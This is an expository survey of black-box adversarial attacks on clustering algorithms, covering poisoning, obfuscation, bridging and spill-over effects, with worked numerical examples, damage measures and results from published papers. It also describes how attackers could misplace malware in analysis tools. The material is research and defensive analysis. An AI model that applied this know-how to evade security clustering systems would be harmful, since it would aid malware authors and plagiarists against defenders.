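# Black-box adversarial attacks on clustering algorithms

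## What a clustering service reveals and what an attacker can change

Clustering divides unlabelled data into groups of similar items. Analysts use it to segment markets and sort web pages, and security teams use it to group malicious software by behaviour. An adversarial attack on clustering changes some of the data to make the groups come out wrong. The attack is black-box when the attacker does not know the algorithm or its configuration and can only submit data and read the result. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, set out a general framework for attacks on clustering and applied it to attackers who know everything about the system. Black-box attacks followed from 2019.

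Some people have a reason to interfere with clustering systems already in use. Malheur, which Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) cite as an example in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, combines clustering with classification to find new kinds of malware. A malware author benefits if a sample is placed in the wrong family, or if the families become too mixed up for analysts to use. AnDarwin groups Android apps to find plagiarised ones, and a plagiarist wants to keep a copied app out of the group that would expose it. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) describes a less obvious motive. By altering one copied app, an attacker could also push unaltered apps into the wrong group, and the tool's operators would lose confidence in it without knowing why its performance fell. Commercial face-album services such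 as Face++, which sort photographs by person, are a third example.

### How the algorithms form groups

A clustering algorithm usually starts from a table of numbers with one row per item and one column per feature, which is a measured property such as the brightness of one pixel or the number of requests a program sends. Each row is a point in space, and the algorithms differ in what they count as a group of points. *Clustering*, part of the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, documents the conventional algorithms that attackers have targeted.

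**k-means** needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. This lowers the total squared distance between points and their centres, but only to a local minimum, so the result depends on the starting positions. The k-means++ variant starts with centres that are far apart.

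**Hierarchical clustering**, in its usual bottom-up form, starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, and cutting it at a chosen height gives a clustering. Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their nearest points, complete linkage by their farthest points, and average linkage by the mean distance over all pairs of points with one from each cluster. Ward's method merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the sum of squared distances within clusters, which makes it similar to k-means.

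**DBSCAN** looks for dense regions. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, a chosen threshold, lie within a distance ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, and a non-core point within ε of a core point joins as a border point. Everything else is noise and belongs to no cluster. **HDBSCAN\*** examines all density levels instead of fixing ε, so it can find both tight and loose clusters in the same dataset. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sonic* that HDBSCAN\* behaves like single linkage when minPts is 1.

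**Spectral clustering** builds a graph whose edges are weighted by the similarity between points. It then uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from that graph to map the points into a low-dimensional space, where it typically runs k-means. With two clusters, this roughly cuts the graph where the cut edges have little weight compared with the edges inside each part.

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also built deep clustering models, in which a neural network learns its own representation of the data. These models return more information than the older algorithms do.

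### What a query returns

A query consists of submitting a table of numbers to the clustering service and receiving the cluster assignments. In the simplest case, the output is a list of integers, one per row, and rows with the same integer belong to the same cluster. The attacker can therefore count the clusters and see which rows are grouped together. Scikit-learn's implementation of DBSCAN labels noise points −1, so a −1 in the output hints that the service uses a density-based algorithm.

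The attacker cannot see the algorithm's name, its parameters (k, ε, minPts, the linkage, the distance measure), or its intermediate products, such as the dendrogram or similarity matrix. Some of this is easy to reconstruct. For example, an attacker who has the data can estimate a cluster's centre well by averaging its rows, and Cinà and colleagues use this estimate to guide their search.

For each item, a deep clustering model computes a membership score for every cluster and assigns the item to the cluster with the highest score. The scores are probabilities that sum to 1, and the model can return them along with the assignments. *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra, 2022) borrows two terms from work on classifiers. An attack is score-based if the attacker sees the probabilities and decision-based if the attacker sees only the final assignments. Face++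 returns only group identifiers, so an attack on it is decision-based. Scores are much more useful to an attacker. If a small change to an image lowers its score for the original cluster from 0.9 to 0.6 but leaves the assignment the same, an attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, while one who sees only assignments can't tell.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

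Biggio and colleagues describe attackers by what they want, what they know, and what they can alter. Goals vary in scope, from a few chosen items to the whole dataset, and in the kind of harm. An integrity violation moves particular items while leaving the rest of the clustering mostly unchanged, whereas an availability violation makes the whole result useless. The framework also includes privacy violations, in which someone uses the clusters to infer facts about the people in the data, but the table below includes no attacks of this kind.

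Knowledge has four parts:

- the data, or failing that a surrogate dataset from the same source;
- the features, meaning how the system turns a raw item into numbers;
- the algorithm, including for example the rule for cutting a dendrogram;
- the parameters and the starting values.

An attacker with all four has perfect knowledge. For an attacker who knows less, the framework puts a probability distribution over the systems that might be in use, and the best attack has the highest expected success under that distribution. An attacker with query access can avoid this calculation by submitting a candidate change and observing how the real algorithm responds.

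Capability is the part of the data the attacker can control. In the 2013 framework, the attacker can add up to a fixed number of items. This model fits malware collection well because analysts gather samples with honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable on purpose, and anyone can send something to them. There may be a limit on how much the attacker can change each item, since malware that no longer runs is useless to its author. The later black-box attacks alter existing rows instead of adding new ones.

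A black-box attacker lacks the algorithm and its parameters. The data and the features are another matter, and here the published attacks are generous.

| Attack | Data and features | Algorithm and parameters | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Known | Known | The attacker's own runs of the algorithm |
| Chhabra and colleagues, 2019 | Known, plus a noisy copy of the distance measure | Unknown | Assignments |
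| Cinà and colleagues, 2020 | Known | Unknown | Assignments |
| Chhabra and colleagues, 2022 | Known | Unknown | Membership scores |
| Villani and colleagues, 2024 | Known | Known | Assignments from a faster stand-in algorithm |

The 2019 paper assumes that the attacker has an approximate distance measure, on the ground that an attacker could learn the measure by observing the system's outputs. Access to the data is less well justified. The 2022 paper calls it a common assumption in this literature but also lists it among its own limitations. Cinà and colleagues tested a weaker attacker by drawing two separate samples of 1,600 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They crafted the attack on one sample and measured the damage on the other. Clustering quality still fell, but this was one experiment on one dataset, and both samples came from the same two kinds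 of garment.

The usual black-box attacker in these papers does not know the algorithm but knows a great deal about everything else. Real attackers may often be in the opposite position. Someone who sends a file to a honeypot cannot see the other files, but can make a fair guess at the algorithm because few clustering algorithms are in common use.

### Poisoning, obfuscation and test-time attacks

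Poisoning means altering or adding data before the algorithm runs so that the grouping changes. Biggio and colleagues use the term for indiscriminate attacks. Their attacker adds items chosen to maximise the distance between the clusterings of the original items before and after the attack. The added items don't have to serve any other purpose, and only have to lie within the normal range of feature values.

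An obfuscation attack hides chosen items inside an existing cluster. The attacker defines an ideal clustering, in which the chosen items join that cluster and all others stay where they were, and then minimises the distance between this ideal and the actual result without changing any item by more than a set limit. Poisoning and obfuscation both alter the data before clustering, but a poisoner wants to disrupt the clustering as much as possible, while an attacker hiding items prefers to leave all other assignments unchanged. The black-box attacks of 2019 and 2020 are closer to poisoning, although they usually aim to push points from one particular cluster towards another.

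Biggio and colleagues ruled out attacks at a later stage because clustering, as they treated it, has no test phase. Unlike a classifier, which learns from one dataset and is then applied to new items, a clustering algorithm only groups the items it is given. Hierarchical clustering, DBSCAN, HDBSCAN\* and spectral clustering all work this way, and scikit-learn's guide classes them as transductive, meaning not designed for new data. k-means can assign a new point to the nearest existing centre, but the black-box attacks of 2019 and 2020 rerun it on the altered dataset.

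In deep clustering, operators train a model once, freeze it, and then use it to assign each new image to a cluster. A test-time attack alters an image so that the frozen model puts it in the wrong cluster. Because the model does not change, altering one image does not affect how the others are clustered, so an attacker who wants widespread damage has to alter many images.

Backdoor attacks use both stages. The attacker adds altered items to the training data so that the trained model reacts to a hidden trigger, then submits inputs containing that trigger. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) applies this kind of attack to deep clustering. According to its survey of earlier work, most poisoning studies of networks trained without labels have measured the damage by later classification or object detection, so they show little about how poisoning affects the clusters.

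### Measuring how much a clustering has changed

An attacker searching for a damaging change needs a measure of damage that doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered, because the numbers are arbitrary. If a service groups six items, A to F, into the clusters ABC and DEF, it might return 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 for one query and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the next. Counting the entries that differ would give six changes, even though the grouping is identical. This can happen without any attack, since k-means may start from different centres and the labels in DBSCAN depend on the order of the rows.

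Suppose an attack moves item C, so that the clusters become AB and CDEF. Each standard measure gives a different value for this change.

The **Frobenius distance** compares pairs of items. Let Y be a table with one row per item and one column per cluster, holding a 1 where the item belongs to the cluster and 0 elsewhere. The product YYᵀ, the co-membership matrix, then has a 1 wherever two items share a cluster, and renaming the clusters leaves it unchanged. With Y′ for the clustering after the attack, the distance is

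d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Five pairs change status in the example: A and B each lose C as a companion, and D, E and F each gain it. The matrix holds every pair twice, so ten entries differ and the distance is √10, about 3.16. Biggio and colleagues, who proposed the measure for attacks, describe it as a count of such pairs. Strictly it is the square root of a count, which does not affect the ranking of candidate attacks. It does grow with the size of the dataset, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.

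The **Rand index** is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree. Here, 10 of the 15 pairs stay together or stay apart, so the index is 0.67. But unrelated clusterings also agree on many pairs. The **adjusted Rand index** (ARI) corrects for this by subtracting the value expected from random clusterings with the same cluster sizes, then rescaling so that identical clusterings still score 1. In the example, four pairs are together both before and after. The number expected by chance is 2.8 and the maximum used in the formula is 6.5, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

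The other family of measures comes from information theory. The entropy H(U) of a clustering U is the uncertainty about which cluster a randomly drawn item belongs to:

H(U) = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

where p(i) is the share of items in cluster i. The mutual information I(U, V) is the amount by which knowing an item's cluster in V reduces that uncertainty:

I(U, V) = Σ p(i, j) log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

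where p(i, j) is the share of items that lie in cluster i of U and in cluster j of V. **Normalised mutual information** (NMI) divides this by √(H(U)H(V)), so that the result runs from 0 to 1. The example scores 0.48.

NMI has the same weakness as the plain Rand index. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters and compared them with a fixed reference. The average NMI rose as the number of clusters rose, most visibly when there were few items per cluster, although every clustering was pure chance. They therefore proposed **adjusted mutual information** (AMI), which in the form that most concerns attacks is

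AMI(U, V) = (I(U, V) − E) / (max{H(U), H(V)} − E)

where E is the mutual information to be expected from random clusterings with the same cluster sizes. In the same tests, the average AMI stayed within a hundredth of zero. The correction matters for attacks because some of them shatter a few clusters into many, and an uncorrected score would make the wreckage look more like the original than it is. For the six items AMI is 0.34.

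Cinà et al. and Villani et al. use the larger of the two entropies in the denominator, as above, whereas scikit-learn's `adjusted_mutual_info_score` uses their average, which changes the score from 0.34 to 0.36. The difference is small, but the denominator is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.

Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the reference clustering has large clusters of equal size, and AMI when it is unbalanced and has some small clusters. Cinà and colleagues chose AMI because an attack that moves one cluster's points into another creates this kind of imbalance. They got similar results on FashionMNIST when they reran the attack to optimise ARI or the Frobenius distance instead.

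If an attack turns two points from the same cluster into noise and both get the label −1, AMI counts them as still clustered together and understates the damage. Villani and colleagues avoid this by giving each noise point its own label before computing the score.

Studies differ in what they compare the altered clustering with. Papers on attacks against conventional algorithms mostly report AMI between the clusterings before and after the attack, which needs no true labels. A low AMI shows that the grouping changed, but the new grouping could in principle be closer to the truth. Work on deep clustering instead reports NMI between the model's output and the known categories of the test images, before and after the attack, so a drop in NMI means the clustering got worse. The attacker cannot target this score directly without the true labels.

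## Why clustering is harder to attack than a classifier, and where it is easier

Suppose a service receives six items with one feature each, with values 0, 0, 4, 5, 10 and 10, and divides them into two clusters using an exact version of k-means, which always finds the split with the lowest squared error. The best split is {0, 0, 4, 5} and {10, 10}, with centres at 2.25 and 10 and a squared error of 20.75. The next-best split, {0, 0, 4} and {5, 10, 10}, has an error of 27.33.

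An attacker who controls only the item at 4 now moves it to the right.

| Position of the moved item | Best split | Squared error | Frobenius distance | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {0, 0, 4, 5} {10, 10} | 20.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.9 | {0, 0, 4.9, 5} {10, 10} | 24.51 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.1 | {0, 0} {5, 5.1, 10, 10} | 24.51 | 4 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| 6 | {0, 0} {5, 6, 10, 10} | 20.75 | 4 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
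| 9 | {0, 0} {5, 9, 10, 10} | 17.00 | 4 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| 9.5 | {0, 0, 5} {9.5, 10, 10} | 16.83 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The clusters stay the same until the moved item passes 5. Then both it and the untouched item at 5 switch clusters. An untouched item that switches because another item moved is called a spill-over sample. When the moved item is at 6, the Frobenius distance is 4, the ARI is −1/14 and the AMI is about 0.09, so the new clustering resembles the old one hardly more than a random clustering would.

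If a classifier has learned the same two groups and has its boundary halfway between the two centres, at 6.125, the boundary stays there whatever the attacker submits. Moving the item from 4 to 6 would not change its label, and the item at 5 would keep its label wherever the attacker moved its neighbour.

### What makes the search difficult

A classifier that labels a cat as a dog has made a mistake, but the clustering service in the example has made none, because it still returns the best split of the data it receives. Moving the item to 6 makes the data a mirror image of the original, so the best split has the same error, 20.75. The result counts as damage only because the item's real value was 4. Attackers therefore have to define success themselves. In their 2019 attack, Chhabra and colleagues chose to maximise the number of points that end up in the target cluster, whether or not the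 altered point is one of them.

The damage also stays flat as the item moves, then jumps. An attacker who moves the item from 4 to 4.01 or 3.99 gets the same assignments back and learns nothing about which direction is better. k-means computes numbers that would help, but the service returns only the assignments. With the moved item at x, the error of the old split minus the error of the split that eventually replaces it is 10x − 50, which is −10 at the start and reaches zero at 5. Because this gap is linear in x, an attacker who got it back from two queries could calculate exactly how far to move the item.

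The boundary depends on all the data, so it moves while the attacker is searching for it. As the item goes from 4 to 4.9, the midpoint between the centres rises from 6.125 to about 6.24. Once the item passes 5, the midpoint drops to about 3.75, below both middle items. Past about 9.14, the best split changes again and the item at 5 returns to its original cluster, so a larger perturbation can do less damage than a smaller one.

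Each query requires clustering the whole dataset again. Cinà and colleagues attacked a set of 1,600 FashionMNIST images. With two clusters, one pass of k-means over that set computes 3,200 distances, which takes little compute. Hierarchical clustering starts from the distances between all pairs of images, nearly 1.3 million, and ten times as many images would mean about a hundred times as many pairs.

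With ordinary k-means, random starts add noise to the answers. On the original six items, a run that starts with centres at 4 and 10 finds the best split. A run that starts at 0 and 4 stops at {0, 0} and {4, 5, 10, 10}, which is the grouping the attacker hopes to cause, so an attacker could record a success without altering anything. An attacker could also wrongly record a failure, because with the moved item at 6, a run that starts at 6 and 10 keeps the old grouping. Repeating each query helps, but it multiplies the number of queries.

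The number of clusters can also change between queries, as Cinà and colleagues point out. DBSCAN with ε = 4.5 and minPts = 2 groups the six items as k-means does, but while the moved item is between 4.5 and 5.5, it returns three clusters, with the two middle items in their own cluster. The attacker has then broken up the victim cluster but has not yet moved anything into the target cluster, so a measure of success needs a score for this outcome.

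### How attackers search a classifier

Researchers have built black-box attacks on classifiers for about a decade. In the first effective one, the attacker queried the real model many times to train a substitute, used full knowledge of the substitute to craft inputs that fooled it, and relied on those inputs to fool the real model too. Later attackers estimated gradients directly by changing the input slightly and measuring how the class probabilities changed, then used those gradients to alter the input further.

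Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, dropped the gradient but kept the scores. Their method breeds a population of altered images and prefers those with a low value of

fitness = (score of the true class) − (highest score of any other class) + λ × (size of the perturbation)

where λ sets the penalty for large changes. Against the Inception-v3 network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of images with a median of 276 queries. No colour value changed by more than 6 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a limit of 24 the median was a single query.

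If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker has to work at the boundary. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, starts from an image that already has the wrong label and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, divide most later label-only attacks into two stages. The attacker first finds some direction that leads to a wrong label and uses binary search to locate the boundary along it. The attacker then adjusts the direction to bring the boundary closer. For an input x with true label y and a classifier F, the quantity to minimise is

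g(v) = min { r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y }

which is the distance to the boundary in direction v.

The methods differ mainly in how they improve v. HSJA samples random points near the boundary to estimate which way it faces. Sign-OPT tries about 200 random changes to the direction at each step and records only whether each one brings the boundary closer. RayS allows only +1 or −1 for each pixel, flips the signs in ever smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if g falls. All three had appeared by 2020. ADBA, a more recent successor to RayS, saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance instead of measuring g exactly for each.

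Work in 2026 has focused on the starting direction. Liu and colleagues choose it from the frequency content of the image, without using a query. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) handles the harder case where the attacker wants a specific wrong label. The method takes an image that already has that label, rotates, crops or recolours it, computes the signs of the differences from the original, and tests the resulting direction with one query. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 3% of its range. GuidedRay succeeded on 14.4% of images within 500 queries and on 81.0% within 5,000. The best of the five older methods in the comparison reached 69.5% within 5,000 queries, and Sign-OPT reached 8.0%.

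### Which steps carry over

Score-based search fails against conventional clustering algorithms because they return only cluster assignments. With only assignments to go on, the evolutionary attack could rank its failed attempts only by their size. Deep clustering models that return membership scores are an exception.

Clustering gives an attacker no gradient to follow, but neither does a classifier that returns only labels. The missing gradient is therefore a weaker objection than it first seems. Chhabra and colleagues use derivative-free search because of it, and Cinà and colleagues suggest that it may explain why so few people studied attacks on clustering. For classifiers that return only labels, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that the label usually changes only when the input is at or near the boundary.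 Attackers get around this by first finding the boundary and then staying close to it.

An attacker can find the boundary by bisection in clustering, as with a classifier, as long as only one point moves and it moves along one line. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) contains a simple version for classifiers of tabular data. The attacker makes increasingly large random changes until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the interval between a point with the old label and a point with the new one. In the six-point example, the moved item belongs with the zeros at position 4 and with the tens at position 10. The attacker tries 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and after ten queries knows the switching point to within 0.01. The cluster numbers can be arbitrary because the attacker only checks which items share the moved item's cluster. However, the clustering must give the same answer each time, and the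 other items must stay where they are.

The same bisection fails if the attacker wants to change the cluster of the untouched item at 5. That item changes cluster only while the moved item lies between 5 and about 9.14. When the moved item is at 4 or 10, the item at 5 stays in the cluster with the zeros, so bisection lacks the successful endpoint it needs. Label-only attacks on classifiers often start from an example of the target class. The equivalent here is placing the moved item at 10, which does not reveal the interval where the attack succeeds. Such an interval can also occur along a line through a classifier's input space, but there the attacker moves the same input whose label matters.

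In principle, if the clustering algorithm has no randomness, Sign-OPT could try to improve the direction v by reducing g(v), defined as the smallest step in that direction that changes the clustering by a required amount. Each improvement would take about 200 full re-clusterings, and if the algorithm uses random starts, they could reverse the signs that Sign-OPT records. The search space is also larger, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an attacker who alters 80 FashionMNIST images controls 62,720. The cluster each altered image joins also depends partly on how the attacker changes the other 79.

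Some ideas from attacks on classifiers still apply in an altered form. An attacker who has the data can run another clustering algorithm on it as a substitute, with no queries needed to train one. GuidedRay uses an example of the target class as a hint, and Cinà and colleagues similarly push points toward the target cluster's centre.

### How a few points can move many

An attacker would have to move the item at 4 by more than 2.125 to change its label under the frozen classifier, and no other label would change. A move of just over 1 changes the cluster of two items in the clustering service. Chhabra and colleagues proved that spill-over samples of this kind can exist for k-means. Attackers can also shift a classifier's boundary by poisoning its training data, but they need access to the data before training. Every query to a clustering service gives the attacker some influence over the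 boundary.

How far that influence extends depends on the algorithm. In *Clustering Oligarchies*, Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) asked how much a small set of added points, which they call an oligarchy, can change the clustering of the original data. They measured the change as the share of pairs of original points that the added points split up or bring together, which equals one minus the Rand index.

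With two clusters, adding an item at 18 makes single linkage and average linkage put all six original items together and leave the new one on its own, so the original division disappears. k-means keeps {0, 0, 4, 5} together and puts the new item with the tens, which gives an error of 63.42, compared with 100.83 if the new item were isolated.

Ackerman and colleagues proved that a few added points can make single, complete and average linkage merge the original clusters, even when those clusters are far apart. If the data can be divided into k clusters so that every distance between clusters is larger than every distance within them, these algorithms always find that division. An attacker can therefore add k − 1 points far from the data and from one another. The algorithm then puts each added point in its own cluster and all the original data in the remaining one. The number of points needed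 does not grow with the dataset, so nine are enough to merge ten clusters of a million items each.

For k-means they proved an upper limit on the damage. Let Y be the original data and O the added points. Suppose Y has k clusters in which every distance between clusters is more than α times every distance within one, no cluster holds more than a share β of the points, and the widest cluster has diameter s. All the data, including the added points, must fit within a diameter of 1. The share of pairs that change is then at most

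(8/α²) × (1 + 4|O| / (|Y|s²)) + 2kβ²

The first part shrinks as the clusters get further apart, and it stays small if the added points are few compared with the original ones. The last part doesn't shrink. Since β is at least 1/k, it is at least 2/k, which for two clusters is 1, so the theorem places no limit on the damage. With ten equal clusters it is 0.2. This rules out merging everything into one cluster, which would change about 90% of pairs, but not replacing the ten clusters with ten unrelated ones of the same size, which would change about 18%. The theorem is therefore good evidence that k-means resists the merging attack that defeats linkage methods, and weaker evidence about subtler rearrangements.

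The limit on the diameter is essential. In the six-point example, k-means also isolates the added item and merges the rest once that item passes about 20.96. Ackerman and colleagues note that a single sufficiently distant outlier can have this effect on all the standard methods they studied. A defender who removes outliers in effect enforces the diameter limit.

Starting centres also matter. Ackerman and colleagues showed that ordinary k-means stays resistant if the analyst runs it many times from random data points and keeps the best result. Guaranteeing this takes roughly 81,000 runs for ten equal clusters and 95% confidence, although fewer may do in practice. If k-means instead starts from points chosen to be as far apart as possible, it becomes as vulnerable as the linkage methods. k-means++ favours distant points but picks them at random, so it falls between these two cases and neither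 result covers it.

Linkage methods are more robust when the attacker moves existing points, as in most of the black-box attacks. *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016) proves that single, average and complete linkage return the same clusters after a small perturbation if the gap between clusters is large enough relative to the size of the perturbation. But moving a point a long way has the same effect as deleting it and adding another elsewhere, so the protection depends on how far the attacker can move points.

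None of these guarantees applies to the original six items. The items at 0 and 5 share a cluster, yet they are as far apart as the items at 5 and 10, which are in different clusters. This lack of separation is why a small move changes the clustering so much.

### Convex clustering, where the safe range is computable

For one type of clustering it is possible to calculate in advance which perturbations are harmless. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, analysed convex clustering, which gives each item xᵢ its own centre yᵢ and minimises

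½ Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

The first sum keeps each centre near its item. The second sum, taken over pairs of items, pulls their centres together with strength γ and weights wᵢⱼ. Items whose centres coincide form a cluster. The problem always has exactly one solution, so the result does not depend on random starts.

Zheng and Li give conditions under which a perturbation leaves the clusters unchanged. In the simplest case, with two clusters and all weights equal to 1, γ must be large enough to hold each cluster together and small enough to keep the two apart. The lower limit is the largest distance within a cluster divided by the number of items in it, for whichever cluster gives the higher value. The upper limit is the distance between the two cluster means divided by the total number of items.

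One of their examples has items at 0, 2, 10 and 14, which form the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 14} if γ is at least 2 and below 2.75. They find that the item at 10 can move between 8.8 and about 22.7 without violating the conditions. That range assumes that someone chooses a suitable γ after each change. If the service keeps γ fixed at 2.5, the safe range is 9 to 19.

They also tested the method on real data, using one measurement from 100 flowers in the Iris dataset and shifting the first five values by the same amount. No flower changed cluster for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six flowers changed at once, so at least one of them was unaltered. The squared Frobenius distance jumped from 0 to 1,128. This agrees with a formula they derive for s of n items moving from one of two clusters to the other:

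squared Frobenius distance = 2s(n − s)

In the six-point example, two of the six items move, so the formula gives 16, the square of the distance in the table. The distance is largest when half the items have moved and falls as more move, so an attacker who maximises it may pass over a perturbation that moves more items.

Zheng and Li framed the attack as a bilevel problem, in which the outer optimisation chooses a perturbation of limited size to maximise the damage and the inner one clusters the altered data. They compared a standard solver, which estimates gradients from small differences, with an exhaustive search over evenly spaced values. On Iris, the solver reached a squared distance of 4,470 in 2.2 seconds, and the exhaustive search reached 4,974 in 12.9 seconds. The exhaustive search also found more damage on two other datasets, as the six-point example would suggest, because small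 differences are zero almost everywhere on a function that changes only in steps. But exhaustive search was practical only because the perturbation was a single number.

Their framework requires a measure of damage that never falls as the perturbation grows. Their Iris results do not fit this well, because the number of changed labels reached its maximum and then dropped to 40 as the shift went from −6 to −8. They assume in all their experiments that the attacker knows the algorithm, and they leave the black-box case to future work.

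### Whether anyone has measured the difference

No published study appears to have attacked both a clustering algorithm and a classifier on the same data with the same power and number of queries. The claim that clustering is harder to attack therefore rests on arguments about the search problem.

The closest experiment is a transfer test by Cinà and colleagues, who made perturbations against k-means++ on 2,000 FashionMNIST images of ankle boots and shirts, then gave the altered images to five classifiers: two support vector machines, two random forests and a neural network. The classifiers' accuracy fell as the perturbations grew. The same changes can therefore harm both kinds of system, but the test doesn't show which kind is easier to attack, because nobody optimised a perturbation against the classifiers for comparison.

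Figures from separate papers don't settle the question either. GuidedRay used up to 5,000 queries to change the label of one image, with perturbations limited to 3% of the pixel range on CIFAR-10. In their main FashionMNIST experiments, Cinà and colleagues used 110 queries, but they altered between 1% and 60% of the victim cluster, and their lowest perturbation limit was 5%.

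## Earlier attacks that know the algorithm

In the first studies of adversarial clustering, the attackers knew the algorithm, so they could work out where a few points would do the most damage.

### Fringes and bridges

Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, considered people who want to hide from an analyst. Their records tend to be unusual because their activities are illicit, but not very unusual because they try to look normal. Such records form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, and many common algorithms fail to detect them. Dutrisac and Skillicorn also subverted more sophisticated algorithms by adding a few carefully chosen records. In one attack, called bridging, the attacker places points between two clusters so that the algorithm merges them.

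The idea came from work on evading surveillance. In the 2007 master's thesis *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, Dutrisac divided surveillance into collecting information, analysing it and acting on it, and argued that earlier evasion methods had neglected the analysis.

Both attacks depend on the algorithm. The algorithm's measure of closeness determines how close a point must be to a cluster to hide in it. A bridge works only if the algorithm merges two groups when a few points lie in the gap between them.

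### Bridges against single linkage

Biggio and colleagues turned these ideas into optimisation problems and solved them approximately for single linkage, which many security tools used at the time. Let D be the original data, A′ the attacker's items, f the clustering algorithm and d the Frobenius distance. The poisoning problem is

maximise d(C, f_D(D ∪ A′)), with at most m items in A′, all within the normal range of feature values

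where C is the clustering before the attack and f_D is the new clustering restricted to the original items. For obfuscation, the attacker starts with items aᵢ to hide and a desired clustering Cᵗ:

minimise d(Cᵗ, f(D ∪ A′)), with ‖aᵢ − aᵢ′‖ ≤ d_max for every item

Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice, because no formula predicts how a dendrogram changes when an attacker adds an item. The attacker could make random changes, rerun the algorithm after each one and keep the best, but finding the optimum this way would take a very large number of runs. Biggio and colleagues instead add one item at a time and use the structure of single linkage to narrow down where to place it.

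For example, with the six items at 0, 0, 4, 5, 10 and 10, single linkage with two clusters cuts the data at its widest gap, between 5 and 10. If the attacker adds an item at 7.5, it divides that gap into two gaps of 2.5, and the widest gap is now between 0 and 4. The original items end up as {0, 0} and {4, 5, 10, 10}, at a Frobenius distance of 4 from the original clustering. Any added item between 6 and 9 has this effect.

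Cutting a dendrogram into k clusters severs k − 1 links, and the best place for a new item is usually on one of them. In the most direct version of the attack, the attacker tries a point on each link, reruns the clustering each time and keeps the most damaging point. A faster version assumes that the point will merge the two clusters it touches, and estimates the damage without rerunning the clustering. The "soft" version also skips the reruns, but replaces each item's assignment with estimated probabilities of belonging to each cluster. This smooths out the jumps in the objective, so the attacker can start a bridge that will need several points to complete.

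Biggio and colleagues ran the attack five times on each of three datasets: artificial points in two banana-shaped groups, malware described by six features of its web traffic, and MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6. They measured damage with two numbers, both of which equal 1 if the clusters don't change. "Split" is the largest number of final clusters that any one original cluster is divided among, and "merge" is the largest number of original clusters with members in any one final cluster.

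| Data | Original items | Items added | Share of all items | Split, random points | Split, best bridge method | Merge, same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 80 | 20 | 20% | 1.15 | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| Malware | 475 | 25 | 5% | 1.00 | 2.76 | 1.12 |
| Digits | 990 | 10 | 1% | 1.00 | 34.0 | 1.02 |

The number of malware clusters rose from about nine to 20 to 25. For the digits, adding two images was enough to raise the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed.

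Bridges mostly split clusters because of the rule for cutting the dendrogram. Biggio and colleagues let the algorithm choose whichever number of clusters brought the result closest to the clustering before the attack. In the six-item example, with the added item at 7.5, the algorithm would cut the tree lower, return {0, 0}, {4, 5} and {10, 10}, and leave the added item in its own cluster. This reduces the distance to the original clustering from 4 to about 2.83, but splits an original cluster. No real service could apply this rule, because it would need to know the original clustering. The rule favours the defender, so a real system under the same attack would do no better on this measure. The split score also needs caution, because it counts a fragment of one image the same as a fragment of a hundred.

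The failure of random points matters more for black-box attacks. On the malware and digit data, single linkage put each random point in its own cluster. Each digit image has 784 features, so a random point almost never lands between two clusters. High dimensionality therefore protects against attackers who add points at random, but not against one who knows where the links between clusters are.

The obfuscation experiment added 100 images of the digit 3, which the attacker wanted to hide among the 6s. The heuristic moves each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6 and stops at d_max. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack almost completely succeeded at a d_max of about 3 to 4, where the altered images still looked like 3s. Beyond 4, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again, because moving the images further removed the bridge that some of them had formed between the other 3s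 and the 6s. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter only the few images needed for the bridge, but they did not test this.

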